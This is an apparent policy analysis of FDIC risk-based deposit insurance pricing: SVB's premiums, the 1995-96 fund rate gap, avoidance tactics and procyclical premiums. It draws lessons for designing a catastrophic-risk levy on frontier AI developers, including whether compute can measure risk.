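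Even the downgrade may have changed SVB's bill very little. The large-bank scorecard uses a weighted average of the six component ratings instead of the overall rating. In the FDIC's small-bank formula, management has a weight of 25 percent and liquidity 10 percent. If the FDIC weighted SVB's ratings the same way, downgrading both by one grade raised the average by only 0.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. That average counts for 30 percent of the main score. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, staff planned in January 2023 to downgrade the rating for interest rate sensitivity too. With the same weights, a one-grade downgrade would have added another 0.1 to the average.

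Three failures can't show that a pricing system is bad, since some low-risk banks will still fail. But all three banks relied heavily on uninsured deposits, so a gap in the FDIC's measures is a better explanation than bad luck. The scorecard's designers had drawn on a crisis caused largely by bad loans. An AI levy based on dangers already known from tests and incidents could similarly miss a new one.

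The size of the loss is a weaker argument against the prices. As of March 2024, the FDIC put the combined loss on SVB and Signature at $22.5 billion, but $19.2 billion came from the government's decision to protect uninsured depositors. Ordinary deposit insurance would have cost the fund about $3.3 billion. Kupiec thinks it would have cost nothing, because the uninsured depositors would have absorbed the losses. The FDIC could reasonably have charged SVB less on the assumption that those depositors were at risk. The government's rescue made that assumption wrong, and other banks had to cover the difference through the special assessment.

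Rosengren and Comati's *Failure of SVB Oversight* blames a wider habit in American supervision of acting forcefully when risks turn into losses rather than when banks take them. SVB's history fits this description. The bank tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021 while keeping an overall rating of 2. By the time the rating fell in June 2022, the bank had $11.2 billion of unrealized losses on bonds.

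## Studies of how banks responded to risk-based premiums

The FDIC charges risky banks more, so comparing banks that pay high and low premiums cannot show whether premiums change behavior. A useful test needs similar banks that faced different premiums. The law accidentally created that situation for six quarters in 1995 and 1996, and *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024) used it to study how banks and savings associations responded.

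### Two funds with different rates

In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the agency that had insured most savings associations and gave the FDIC two funds to run. The Bank Insurance Fund covered most commercial banks, and the Savings Association Insurance Fund covered most savings associations. From 1993 both funds set premiums from the same nine-cell schedule, and the law required the FDIC to cut a fund's rates once it reached its target size.

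The bank fund reached its reserve target in May 1995, much sooner than lawmakers expected. Banks had become far more profitable in 1993, and the FDIC's list of problem institutions shrank from more than 1,000 in the fall of 1992 to 472 at the end of 1993. The savings fund filled more slowly because nearly half of its premiums went toward other costs of the savings and loan crisis. Most of its members were still paying 23 basis points at the end of 1996, six quarters after the bank fund's rates began to fall. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that a gap in premiums of about 20 basis points would cost savings fund members $1.4 billion a year, or roughly 18 percent of their 1994 pretax income.

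A 1989 law prohibited institutions from moving to the cheaper fund. By the 1990s banks and savings associations did much of the same business, but the average savings fund member still had half of its assets in home loans, compared with 17 percent for the average bank fund member. To find similar institutions, Shoukry estimated each one's probability of belonging to the savings fund, given its characteristics before the gap opened, and dropped those below 10 percent or above 90 percent. This left 565 savings fund members and 539 bank fund members, with an average of 47 percent and 40 percent of their assets in home loans, respectively. Shoukry then compared how the two groups changed over time, so that lasting differences between them would not affect the results.

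The funds' schedules also differed in how much an institution's rate changed for each one-step change in its measured risk. The table shows how many basis points an institution saved in 1996 by moving up one category.

| Improvement | Savings fund | Bank fund |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized to adequately capitalized, with a CAMELS rating of 3 | 1 | 14 |
| CAMELS 4 or 5 to CAMELS 3, well capitalized | 3 | 14 |
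| CAMELS 3 to CAMELS 1 or 2, well capitalized | 3 | 3 |
| Adequately to well capitalized, with a CAMELS rating of 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose an undercapitalized institution with a rating of 3 and $1 billion of deposits raised enough capital to move up a group. It would save $1.4 million a year if the bank fund insured it, but only $100,000 if the savings fund did.

### Whether steeper rates made banks safer

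For each quarter, Shoukry estimated whether bank fund members outside the best category were more likely to move to a cheaper category than savings fund members in similar condition. They were more likely to do so around the time of the rate gap, and bank fund members already in the best category were also less likely to drop out of it. In most quarters when both funds charged the same rates, there was no clear difference.

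This is the best evidence that risk-based premiums change behavior. Both groups faced the same capital rules and the same threat of closure, so prompt corrective action is a much less likely explanation here than in a comparison of banks before and after 1993. The samples were also large, with more than 600 weaker institutions and more than 10,000 in the best category each quarter in the working-paper version (Shoukry, 2020). A similar study of an AI risk levy would be impossible with only a handful of frontier developers.

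But the size of the effect is unclear because Shoukry plots logistic regression coefficients, which show how being in the bank fund changed the odds of moving up or down, without converting them into probabilities. A coefficient of 0.5, for instance, multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If 10 percent of weak institutions would otherwise have improved in a quarter, that would raise the share to 15.5 percent, but if only 2 percent would have improved, it would raise the share to 3.3 percent.

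The rates give a stronger reason for doubt. At the end of 1995, about three-quarters of the bank fund's weaker members were in the two categories one step below the best. Moving up to the best category from either one saved 3 basis points in both funds, so most weak bank fund members had no more to gain by improving than their counterparts in the savings fund. Similarly, a bank in the best category that slipped one step paid 3 basis points more in either fund. Falling further did raise premiums more in the bank fund, and some banks may have cared especially about paying nothing. Still, Shoukry's estimates combine banks whose incentives changed a lot with banks whose incentives hardly changed, so they cannot show that the price difference caused the improvement.

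The recovery of commercial banks could explain part of the result, because it filled the bank fund early and would have moved weak banks into better categories whatever premiums they paid. This explanation is less likely because Shoukry controls for each institution's capital, rating and bad loans, and because the difference between the funds mostly disappears after 1996. But some of the difference appeared before the rates changed. Shoukry attributes this to banks preparing in advance, since examiners might visit only once a year and a bank that wanted a better rating in time for the new schedule had to improve early. That is plausible, but a recovery already under way would produce the same pattern.

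The test of steepness also uses a broader set of institutions than the 1,104 that Shoukry matched for similarity. The study's other main results, on funding, profits and lending, held up when Shoukry widened, narrowed and removed the limits on which institutions counted as similar. These checks did not cover the test of steepness.

Finally, a bank that moves to a better category by raising its capital or improving its rating may not reduce its chance of failure by as much as the FDIC's historical failure rates suggest. A bank that raises its capital ratio just enough to cross a threshold is probably riskier than the typical bank in its new category.

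### The effect on profits

A premium can deter risk only if the bank cannot easily avoid its cost. Shoukry found that the rate gap lowered savings fund members' return on assets (annual profit divided by total assets) by 16.5 basis points relative to bank fund members. This was about a fifth of their previous return, or $1.65 million a year for an institution with $1 billion in assets. The estimate covers the first four quarters of the gap and excludes the one-time charge that savings fund members paid later in 1996.

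The gap in rates averaged about 21 basis points of deposits over those four quarters, or roughly 18 basis points of assets before tax. Savings fund members therefore seem to have offset little of the gap.

Shoukry compares this loss with what banks gained by taking risks. Among institutions that all paid a premium of 23 basis points between 1993 and mid-1995, those with less capital or a worse rating did not earn more. An extra percentage point of capital was associated with a return on assets about 9 basis points higher. Shoukry concludes that relatively small differences in premiums may be enough to deter excessive risk.

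That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The loss of 16.5 basis points came from a rate gap of about 20 basis points, but a bank that slipped from a rating of 2 to 3 paid only 3 basis points more. Profitable banks also find it easier to build capital, so the link between capital and profits does not show that caution raises profits. And if extra risk earned nothing, banks would have had little reason to take it even under a flat rate, and premiums would have had little moral hazard to reduce. Shoukry acknowledges that the averages may hide banks that did profit from risk, and those banks matter most to the insurer.

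The working paper also reports almost no effect on profits at the largest institutions. These institutions may have relied less on deposits, which were then the assessment base, or been better at avoiding the charge. If they were better at avoiding it, frontier AI developers might also avoid a risk levy, because they too are large companies.

### Higher premiums without steeper ones

An earlier study, *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (2004), seems to contradict Shoukry. Karels and Weber found that bank risk rose after premiums did. They argue that a bank aiming for a certain return will take more risk to make up for higher premiums.

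Their data cover 1972 to 1995, when the effective rate climbed from about 3 basis points to more than 24 before falling to 4. For each year, they sorted banks by size into 20 equal groups. They measured a group's risk by how widely returns on assets varied among its banks, relative to the group's average return. Because risk, profits, lending and funding affect one another, they estimated equations for all four together.

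The main weakness is that every bank faced the same rate until 1993. The study has 480 observations, one for each group in each year, but only 24 yearly premiums. Congress and the FDIC raised premiums because banks were failing, so it is hard to tell whether high premiums caused risk or risk caused high premiums. Karels and Weber used the previous year's premium, but this helps only a little when a banking crisis lasts for years. They also found that higher premiums went with more reliance on deposits, the opposite of what they had expected. This suggests their estimates reflected other changes in banking over the period.

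When Karels and Weber left out the two groups of largest banks, the link between premiums and risk was no longer statistically significant in their main model and was weak in an alternative one.

Even if Karels and Weber's finding is right, it is about the level of premiums, not how steeply they rise with risk. An AI risk levy would resemble the premiums they studied if it charged every developer more after an industry-wide scare but did not charge risky developers more than safe ones.

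### Before and after 1993

Another group of studies looks for risk-shifting, in which a bank makes the insurer's guarantee more valuable by taking more risk but does not pay for the increase. According to Hovakimian and colleagues, a study of 30 large American banks from 1976 to 1986 found risk-shifting in only a fifth of them. A later study of 123 banks from 1985 to 1994 found it on average, and it was particularly strong among banks with little capital.

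*Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks with Different Deposit Insurance Assessments* (Chang and Ho, 2017) compares banks' behavior before and after the FDIC introduced risk-based premiums. Risk-shifting fell significantly but did not disappear, especially among banks that had little capital or paid high premiums. Large banks did not shift more risk than small ones after the reform.

This comparison cannot separate the effects of the new premiums from those of prompt corrective action or the economic recovery. Chang and Ho's study period also runs to 2008, so it includes the years when most banks paid no premiums. They note that the system did not price risk effectively in the early 2000s.

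Shoukry describes a 1998 study by Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian of how bank share prices reacted to news about the reform before it took effect. Shares in healthy, well-capitalized banks gained on news that made risk-based premiums more likely, and shares in risky banks lost. Investors evidently expected the reform to reduce the cross-subsidy, but these price changes don't show whether banks went on to lend more carefully.

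### Comparisons between countries

At the end of 2018, fewer than half of the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers used any form of risk-based pricing. Researchers can therefore test whether banks shift less risk in countries whose insurers use it.

Hovakimian and colleagues studied 390 banks in 56 countries between 1991 and 1999. They used share prices and Merton's option formula to estimate the fair premium for each bank, then measured how much the premium rose when the bank's assets became more volatile. A larger rise means the bank can gain more by taking risks at the insurer's expense.

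In countries with no formal deposit insurance, where banks might still expect a government rescue, one extra percentage point of volatility raised the fair premium by 16 basis points. In countries with formal insurance and no safeguards, the increase was 23 basis points. The safeguards studied were risk-based premiums, coverage limits and coinsurance, which makes depositors bear part of any loss. In countries with all three, greater volatility slightly lowered the fair premium, so banks on average gained nothing by taking more risk.

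Countries that choose risk-based premiums may also have better supervisors, courts and accounting rules, which could reduce risk-shifting on their own. When Hovakimian and colleagues corrected for this self-selection, the effect of risk-based premiums on risk-shifting was no longer statistically significant. The correction cut the sample by more than half, which makes any effect harder to detect. But risk-based premiums also had no significant effect among countries that adopted deposit insurance during the 1990s, while coverage limits did have a significant effect.

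The study records only whether a country's premiums vary with risk. A country that charged nearly every bank the same rate would count the same as one whose rates differed widely, so the results cannot show how much premiums need to vary with risk.

### How banks avoided premiums

The rate gap of 1995 and 1996 also encouraged institutions to try to avoid the higher charge. William Cooper, who ran the savings association TCF, complained that it paid $10 million to $12 million a year on $5 billion of deposits, while Bank of America paid $2,000 on about $200 billion. TCF was one of seven companies that applied for bank charters in response. They planned to open bank branches inside their existing offices and offer higher interest rates there, so that customers would move their deposits into the fund with the lower premiums.

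Some banks found a loophole that required no action from customers. A bank that had bought deposits from a savings association had to keep paying the savings fund for them, so it could belong to one fund and owe premiums to both. When such a bank sold deposits, the FDIC's rules counted them differently for the seller and the buyer.

In the working paper's example, a bank has $10 billion in deposits, of which $6 billion count toward the savings fund and $4 billion toward the bank fund. It sells $5 billion to another bank. Because the seller's total halves, its savings fund deposits also halve, from $6 billion to $3 billion. But the rules treat the buyer as having received the $4 billion of bank fund deposits first, so only $1 billion of its purchase counts toward the savings fund. The savings fund now covers $4 billion instead of $6 billion, and at 23 basis points the two banks together save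 $4.6 million a year.

Home Savings of America did something close to this in mid-1995, when it sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial. Home Savings' deposits in the savings fund fell by about $7 billion that year, while Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion. Home Savings' parent company reported that its savings fund premiums fell from $79.9 million in 1995 to $55.1 million in 1996. Shoukry found that banks with deposits in both funds were generally more likely to sell deposits during the gap. The FDIC closed the loophole in December 1996, the last month in which banks could save much by using it.

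Savings fund members also replaced deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders that fund mortgage lenders. The FDIC did not charge for this borrowing. Shoukry estimates that deposits fell by about 1.2% of liabilities relative to similar bank fund members. For an institution with $1 billion of liabilities, that is a $12 million drop, which would save less than $28,000 a year on a premium bill of about $2.1 million. The small saving helps explain why the rate gap still hurt profits so much. Members may have been preparing for a longer gap, since nobody knew how or when Congress would end it.

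The shift was small for each institution, but this kind of shift can hurt the insurer. *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (2002), an FDIC working paper, found that for most of the industry, the FDIC's risk exposure rises when banks replace domestic deposits with other funding.

Savings fund members also tried to earn more from their assets. Compared with similar bank fund members, their lending grew about 1.5 percentage points faster per year, their securities holdings grew about 9 points more slowly, and they kept less cash. Shoukry found no strong evidence that they moved into riskier types of loan or that many more of their loans went bad. But loans are harder to sell quickly than securities, so these institutions became less able to meet sudden withdrawals. Higher premiums may have a different effect in a crisis. According to the ABA Banking Journal,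 FDIC researchers found that they slowed lending in those conditions.

Savings fund members did all this even though their own rates had not risen. They may have been responding to cheaper competition or to the prospect of a special charge. A levy that cut some developers' bills could change the behavior of rivals whose bills stayed the same.

The 2011 change in the assessment base removed the advantage of replacing deposits with other borrowing, because banks now paid premiums on both. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013), in *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities*, found that American banks moved back toward more stable deposits and passed the new charge on to their wholesale lenders, the institutions that lend banks large sums. Shoukry argues that premiums should now discourage risk more than they did in the 1990s, since banks have lost one way of avoiding them. But the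 overall effect of the 2011 change on financial stability was mixed, according to Central Banking's *BIS paper finds higher US bank taxes may have only moved stability*.

The wider base also created a problem, because it counts a dollar of safe assets the same as a dollar of risky ones. Banks had been borrowing from one another overnight and keeping the money at the Federal Reserve, which paid a slightly higher interest rate. Suppose a bank borrows $1 billion at 0.10 percent and earns 0.25 percent, for a profit of $1.5 million a year. A premium of 5 basis points reduces that profit by $500,000, and one of 20 basis points turns it into a loss.

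*Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk* (Kim and Rezende, 2023) measures how premiums affect banks' behavior by using a kink in the premium schedule, where the rate starts to rise more or less steeply. Banks just above and below the kink are much alike, so a matching bend in their behavior there is probably due to the premium. The method works best for banks near the kink and does not show whether they became riskier overall. The paper found that premiums made banks want to hold less money at the Federal Reserve, which carries no credit risk, and to lend more to other banks, which carries some. A charge on the whole balance sheet can therefore discourage even the safest uses of money. Similarly, an AI risk levy on all of a developer's computing power would make safety testing more expensive.

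## Evidence that premiums rise in bad times and fall in good ones

A premium's effect on a bank depends on when the bank has to pay it. Hess and Rhee (2022), in *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, give the example of Zions Bancorporation, a large bank holding company in Utah. In 2007 it earned $502 million and its banks paid the FDIC $6.5 million. In 2009 it lost $1.2 billion and its banks paid $100.5 million. Premiums that move this way are procyclical, meaning they can amplify booms and slumps, because they leave banks with more money to lend in a boom and less in a slump.

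Premiums can rise in a slump for two reasons. First, bank failures drain the insurance fund and the surviving banks have to refill it, which raises every bank's rate, whether or not that bank has become riskier. Second, a bank's own risk measures may worsen as its borrowers default and losses reduce its capital. This raises the rate only for banks that now look more likely to fail, which is at least partly what a risk-based premium should do.

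### Refilling the fund

Under the rules of the 1990s, most banks paid no premiums while the fund was full. But if the reserve ratio fell below 1.25 percent and the FDIC could not restore it within a year, the law required premiums of at least 23 basis points until the fund recovered. A run of failures could therefore raise a healthy bank's rate from 0 to 23 basis points.

In 2001 the FDIC compared these rules with its own proposal, under which banks would always pay for their risk, get a rebate when the fund was full, and pay a surcharge when it was low. In the agency's example, the surcharge recovered 30 percent of the fund's shortfall each year instead of all of it. The table shows what a bank with $6.5 billion in assessable deposits would owe per year, in millions of dollars.

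| Bank's risk group | Old rules, reserve ratio 1.4% | Old rules, reserve ratio 1.1% | Proposal, reserve ratio 1.4% | Proposal, reserve ratio 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0 | 7.19 | −0.07 | 1.38 |
| Middle | 0 | 7.19 | 1.23 | 2.69 |
| Riskiest | 0 | 7.19 | 3.20 | 4.65 |

Under the old rules, the safest bank's bill would rise from nothing to $7.2 million, and the riskiest bank would pay the same amount. Under the proposal, the safest bank's bill would rise by about $1.5 million. The difference between the safest and riskiest banks' bills would not change, so the reward for being safe would stay the same throughout the cycle.

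The FDIC warned that in hard times the old rules could cut banks' pretax income by almost $9 billion, and that this could reduce lending by more than $60 billion. The lending estimate assumes that banks hold a fixed amount of capital for each dollar of loans, so each dollar of lost income reduces lending by about seven dollars. Banks with capital to spare would not have to cut lending that much.

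Shaffer (1997), in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, argued that volatile premiums are expensive even outside a crisis. If premiums rise and fall with the fund's losses, bank profits vary more, and shareholders demand a higher return to compensate. Shaffer put the cost at $1.2 billion a year using losses since 1934, and at $4.4 billion using only those since 1980. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that banks make up each year's losses immediately, whereas the law let the FDIC spread the recovery over up to 15 years.

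Shaffer also calculated that varying premiums had cost banks more than $100 billion in lost earnings and investments between 1953 and 1993. This is hard to believe, because banks paid less than the average rate for most of that period and much more only at the end. The interest on their early savings should have left them better off.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes legislation for Congress, objected to the fund target itself. Some lawmakers wanted to replace the fixed target with a range, so that the fund could shrink somewhat before premiums rose. According to the CBO's *Modifying Federal Deposit Insurance* (2005), a range that extended below 1.25 percent would only delay the jump in premiums, and would make it sharper because banks would have paid in less beforehand. The CBO thought it would be better to set a minimum premium that covered average long-run losses and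 let the fund rise and fall.

American Banker reported that Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Wescott, a former White House economist, endorsed many of the FDIC's reform ideas, including more refined risk-based premiums. They did so in a report they wrote for the agency (Blinder and Wescott (2001), in *Reform of Deposit Insurance*).

### The fund in the financial crisis

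The reform that Congress passed in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis, directed the FDIC to build up the fund in good years so that it would not have to raise premiums sharply in bad ones. But the reform also gave older banks credits that worked against this goal. The CBO had pointed out that such credits could help steady premiums if banks could use them only when losses were high. Instead, the credits offset premiums in 2007, when only three banks failed. *Deposit Insurance*, the FDIC's history of how it managed the fund during and after the crisis, attributes the fund's lack of progress to the credits and the growth of insured deposits. The reserve ratio was 1.21 percent at the end of 2006 and 1.22 percent a year later.

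Over the next two years, 165 banks failed. The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. In January 2009 the FDIC raised every bank's rate by 7 basis points, which roughly doubled the rate for the safest banks. In June it imposed a special assessment, a one-time charge on top of regular premiums, which raised $5.5 billion. Insured banks as a group lost $3.7 billion that quarter.

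The special assessment was meant to keep the fund's balance above zero, but the balance turned negative the following quarter and stayed negative for seven quarters. The balance subtracted losses the FDIC expected from future failures, so it could be negative while the FDIC still had cash. But the cash was shrinking too, and in September 2009 the FDIC projected that by early 2010 it would need more than it had.

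The FDIC then found a less harmful way to collect. It made banks pay more than three years of premiums in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion on December 30, 2009. Banks could record the payment as an asset and expense it gradually, so it did not immediately reduce their earnings or capital. Most banks also had cash to spare. Even after the payment, cash and balances at other institutions averaged 8 percent of banks' assets at the end of 2009, compared with 5 percent between 2003 and 2007.

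Prepayment solved the insurer's shortage of cash, but it did not reduce what banks owed, and they still had to absorb the higher premiums each quarter. It also works only if the industry has money when the insurer needs it.

### When banks' own risk goes up

Premiums would still vary without the fund target, because fair premiums also rise in a slump. Pennacchi (2004), in *Risk-Based Capital Standards, Deposit Insurance, and Procyclicality*, measured how much fair premiums varied for 42 American banks between 1987 and 1996, a period of many failures followed by a strong recovery.

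Pennacchi's remedy was to divide each bank's insurance into overlapping contracts. If the contracts last five years, each covers a fifth of the bank's deposits, and one expires every year. The insurer sets a new price only for the contract being renewed. Suppose a bank pays 5 basis points on all five contracts when a recession raises the fair price of a new one to 55. The bank's average rate rises to (4 × 5 + 55) ÷ 5 = 15 basis points. If the price of a new contract stays at 55, the average reaches 25 the next year and 55 once all five contracts have been renewed.

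For the average bank in the study, this cut the standard deviation of the fair premium (how much it typically varied around its average) from 18.0 basis points to 7.3. But it raised the average fair premium from 12.1 basis points to 16.0, even though the insurer's expected losses fell slightly, from 7.9 basis points to 7.1. The higher premium compensates for risk that moves from the banks to taxpayers, who have to cover more of the losses in a recession if premiums do not rise to meet them.

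Pennacchi's most striking example is First Chicago NBD, whose fair one-year premium reached 92 basis points in 1991. With five-year contracts, the premium would have been 16 basis points. The 92 figure is hard to reconcile with Pennacchi's own table, which lists the bank's average one-year premium over the decade as only 2.7 basis points. One year at 92 would put the ten-year average above 9 even if the premium were zero in the other nine years. The averages for all 42 banks are a better guide to how much longer contracts can smooth premiums.

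Smoothing also weakens the incentive to be careful. A bank that takes more risk today pays the higher price on only a fifth of its deposits in the first year. If it stays risky, it eventually pays that price on all of them, but a bank that takes the extra risk only briefly can avoid much of the cost. Pennacchi concedes that longer contracts increase moral hazard and that supervisors would have to watch banks more closely.

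Pennacchi also found, mathematically rather than from the data on the 42 banks, that risk-based premiums are less procyclical than risk-based capital rules. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and deposits of $95 million, and regulators require capital of 8 percent of assets. If the bank cannot sell new shares, it has to shrink its assets to $62.5 million for its $5 million of capital to be enough. If the insurer instead charged the 19 basis points that Merton's formula gives for such a bank with asset volatility of 4 percent, the bank would owe about $180,000. Its assets would fall by that amount instead of by $37.5 million.

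The proof compares a system that relies only on capital rules with one that relies only on premiums. Real banks face both, and paying premiums reduces the capital a bank has to meet its requirement. For a bank at an 8 percent minimum, an extra $1 million in premiums could force a cut of $12.5 million in assets. Premiums are therefore gentler than capital rules only if regulators relax the capital rules in a slump. Pennacchi recommends a policy of this kind.

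### Whether higher premiums reduced lending

It is hard to show that premiums reduce lending in a recession, because banks lend less in recessions anyway. Hess and Rhee used the January 2009 premium increase because the FDIC applied it to every bank regardless of condition. They also excluded banks whose risk category changed around that time, so that the results would not reflect increases caused by a bank's own condition.

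To control for the recession, the study compares banks with credit unions, nonprofit lenders that have their own federal insurer. Credit unions faced the same economy but did not have to pay more that quarter. The study covers 8,151 banks and 5,534 credit unions and compares the quarter before each change in premiums with the quarter after it.

After the increase of 7 basis points, quarterly loan growth at banks fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to credit unions. It fell more, by about 2 points, at banks with less than $100 million in assets. These banks relied more on deposits, which were then the assessment base. The estimated fall at banks with more than $10 billion in assets was 1.15 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as at the small banks.

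The reverse case supports the finding. In late 2009, credit unions had to pay their own insurer about 10 basis points while banks' rates did not change, and loan growth at credit unions fell by 1.4 points relative to banks. If the recession had simply hurt banks more, credit unions should not have fallen behind then.

But the effect seems too large for premiums alone to explain. An average bank in the study with $100 million in assets had about $83 million in deposits and $64 million in loans. The premium increase cost this bank about $58,000 a year, while a 1.6-point fall in loan growth reduced its lending by about $1 million in one quarter. That is about $17 of lost lending for each dollar of added annual premium, more than twice the ratio in the FDIC's 2001 warning. A fall that large would make sense only if nearly every bank was short of capital and immediately cut its lending to offset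 a full year of higher premiums.

Differences between banks and credit unions may account for some of the fall. Real estate loans made up 72 percent of lending at banks and 38 percent at credit unions. Business loans fell sharply at banks that quarter, and credit unions made very few of them. Hess and Rhee reweighted the small institutions so that the two groups matched in size, real estate lending and other characteristics, and still found a fall of about 2 points. The comparison covers only one quarter before the change and one after, so it cannot show whether banks were already falling behind.

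Hess and Rhee's check on the 1990s raises further doubts. They estimate that when premiums fell by 19 basis points for bank fund members in 1995, those members' quarterly loan growth rose by 24 percentage points relative to that of savings fund members. That increase is too large to be a plausible response to the saving. When savings fund members got their own cut in 1997, lending did not respond significantly, which Hess and Rhee attribute to institutions having expected the cut.

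Higher premiums probably reduced lending in early 2009, particularly at small banks, but by less than 1.6 points. Hess and Rhee's recommendation does not depend on the exact number. If the FDIC eventually has to raise premiums, raising them in a boom will do less damage than raising them in a crisis.

### Remedies and their limits

After the crisis, the FDIC estimated how large a fund it would need to keep premiums steady. It simulated the years from 1950 to 2010, which included two banking crises. Moderate, stable rates would have kept the fund above zero throughout only if the reserve ratio had exceeded 2 percent before each crisis. The agency therefore adopted 2 percent as its long-run target. Congress had removed the cap on the fund's size in 2010, and the FDIC suspended dividends to banks indefinitely. It planned to lower rates in steps as the fund grew, instead of dropping them to zero.

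This is close to what Shaffer and the CBO had recommended. Shaffer thought a constant average rate between 9 and 15 basis points of deposits would be sustainable, with the government lending to the fund if it ran out of money. The CBO calculated that the FDIC's original flat rate of 8.33 basis points would have almost covered its costs over the long run. Both proposals concern the average rate, so the FDIC could still charge risky banks more than safe ones.

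A large fund takes a long time to build, and the pressure to stop building it is strongest when banks are doing well. The FDIC proposed cutting rates in 2026, when the reserve ratio was still far below the 2 percent target. Two crises are also a small sample from which to conclude that 2 percent is enough.

Another remedy is to judge a bank's risk over a longer period. The FDIC argued in 2001 that a bank making risky loans may be very unlikely to fail within a year but much more likely to fail within three to five. A premium based on the longer period can therefore rise when the bank makes the loans, while it still has the profits to pay. The FDIC also wanted to base rates on losses over a mix of good and bad years rather than on forecasts of the business cycle, which could themselves make premiums volatile.

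The 2016 small-bank formula has a three-year horizon, but it uses current earnings and bad loans, and in a recession earnings fall and bad loans increase. A longer horizon makes premiums less procyclical only to the extent that the insurer can recognize risky lending before the losses appear.

Where these measures fall short, the insurer has to collect the money afterward. The FDIC spread the special assessment for the 2023 failures over a longer period than the 2009 one, which made it easier for banks to pay but did not tie it more closely to their risk.

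### The timing of an AI levy

We can only reason about how an AI risk levy would behave over time, because we have no evidence. Suppose a law makes five frontier developers pay a combined $2 billion a year until a fund reaches $20 billion. If nothing goes wrong, the fund will be full in ten years, and the developers will have a strong case for paying less, as banks did in 1950. By then their models may be far more capable than when the levy began, so the charge would disappear while the risk was growing.

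Legislators could learn very little from those ten quiet years. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, the probability of a decade without one is about 99 percent. If the chance is one in 100, the probability is still about 90 percent. The FDIC can learn from small failures in a typical year, but a fund for catastrophes might go decades without a claim even if the levy was much too low.

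An accident would have the opposite effect. If it emptied the fund and bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would have to pay $5 billion each to refill it, however careful they had been. Thousands of banks share the cost of refilling the FDIC's fund, so even a sharp increase in premiums is a modest share of each bank's assets. With only four developers sharing the cost, one of them could owe more than it could pay.

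One argument for making developers pay for each other's accidents is that it might encourage them to police one another. Shaffer acknowledged that premiums linked to recent losses might have this effect on banks, but doubted that more than 9,000 banks could do it. A handful of frontier developers could watch each other much more easily, which is the idea behind Friedman's shared liability. Developers would have to know before an accident how much they would owe, because a special assessment that legislators invented afterwards would come too late to give them a reason to watch their rivals.

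The timing of payments would also depend on what the levy is charged on. If it were charged on revenue or computing power, developers would pay more in a boom without any change in the rate. That is better timing than the FDIC managed, because developers would pay most when they had the most money. But a fund with a fixed dollar target would also fill sooner, so pressure to cut the rate would come earlier. If customers left after an accident and revenue fell, the government would need a higher rate to refill the fund.

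The simplest solution is not to have a fund target. Banks need a fund because depositors have to get their money back quickly. An AI levy would work mainly by deterrence, so the government could refund the revenue, as the FDIC proposed to do with its surplus. If the government also wanted a fund for victims, it could fill the fund by varying a common surcharge, without changing the difference between what safe and risky developers pay.

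Pennacchi's overlapping contracts would be less useful for AI developers. They suit banks partly because a bank's capital tends to return to its usual level, closing about 18 percent of the gap each year in Pennacchi's data. AI capabilities have no usual level. If the right charge for a developer doubled every year, from $1 million in the first year to $16 million in the fifth, averaging the five would give a charge of $6.2 million, less than 40 percent of the right charge for the fifth year. Contracts that priced in future growth could avoid this shortfall, but only if someone could forecast that growth five years ahead.

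### Whether slowing AI development after an accident would be a harm

Economists worry that procyclical premiums reduce lending in a recession. Sound businesses then cannot borrow, so they invest less and lay people off, which makes the recession worse. It is less obvious that slower AI development after an accident would be bad.

One view is that raising AI developers' charges after a serious accident, and so slowing development, would be a benefit. The accident would be evidence that the technology is more dangerous than people thought, and other developers may be using the same methods, so higher charges would correct a price that had been too low. A slowdown would also give researchers time to find out what went wrong. While a credit squeeze can cause more bank failures, a pause in training does not make the next AI accident more likely in the same way.

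The opposing view is that a sudden charge would slow the wrong things. A developer short of money might cut safety testing before it cut the work that brings in customers. It might also rush out a new AI model, much as weak banks took more risk in response to a surcharge in Calem and Rob's model. Smaller developers might suffer most, as small banks seem to have done in 2009, while competitors in countries without a levy carried on as before. Delays would also harm people who would have benefited from the technology, for example from new medicines.

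Which view is right depends largely on why the charge goes up. If assessors learn from the accident that a particular practice is dangerous, charging more for that practice gives developers a reason to stop it, and any slowdown falls on the dangerous work. If the government raises the charge only to refill a fund, careful and reckless developers both pay more, and the increase gives neither a reason to change. A government that wanted a general pause after an accident could order one directly instead of relying on a higher charge to cause it.

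## Whether AI developers can be ranked and charged by catastrophic risk

A government has to measure the danger of a practice before it can charge a developer more for it. Bank supervisors could use capital ratios, loan losses and records of thousands of past bank failures. For AI, the available measures are computing power, safety grades, tests, incident reports and expert forecasts. Some of these help show which developers are riskier, but none gives a reliable estimate of the risk in dollars.

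### Compute and pretraining loss

Trout's fee and Friedman's formula both use compute, which is easy to count. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that make compute look like a poor guide to risk. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

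A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations, comparing it with the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both figures may be right. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. But if a levy charged $100 million for 10²⁶ operations and rose in proportion, a tenfold overestimate would raise that bill to $1 billion.

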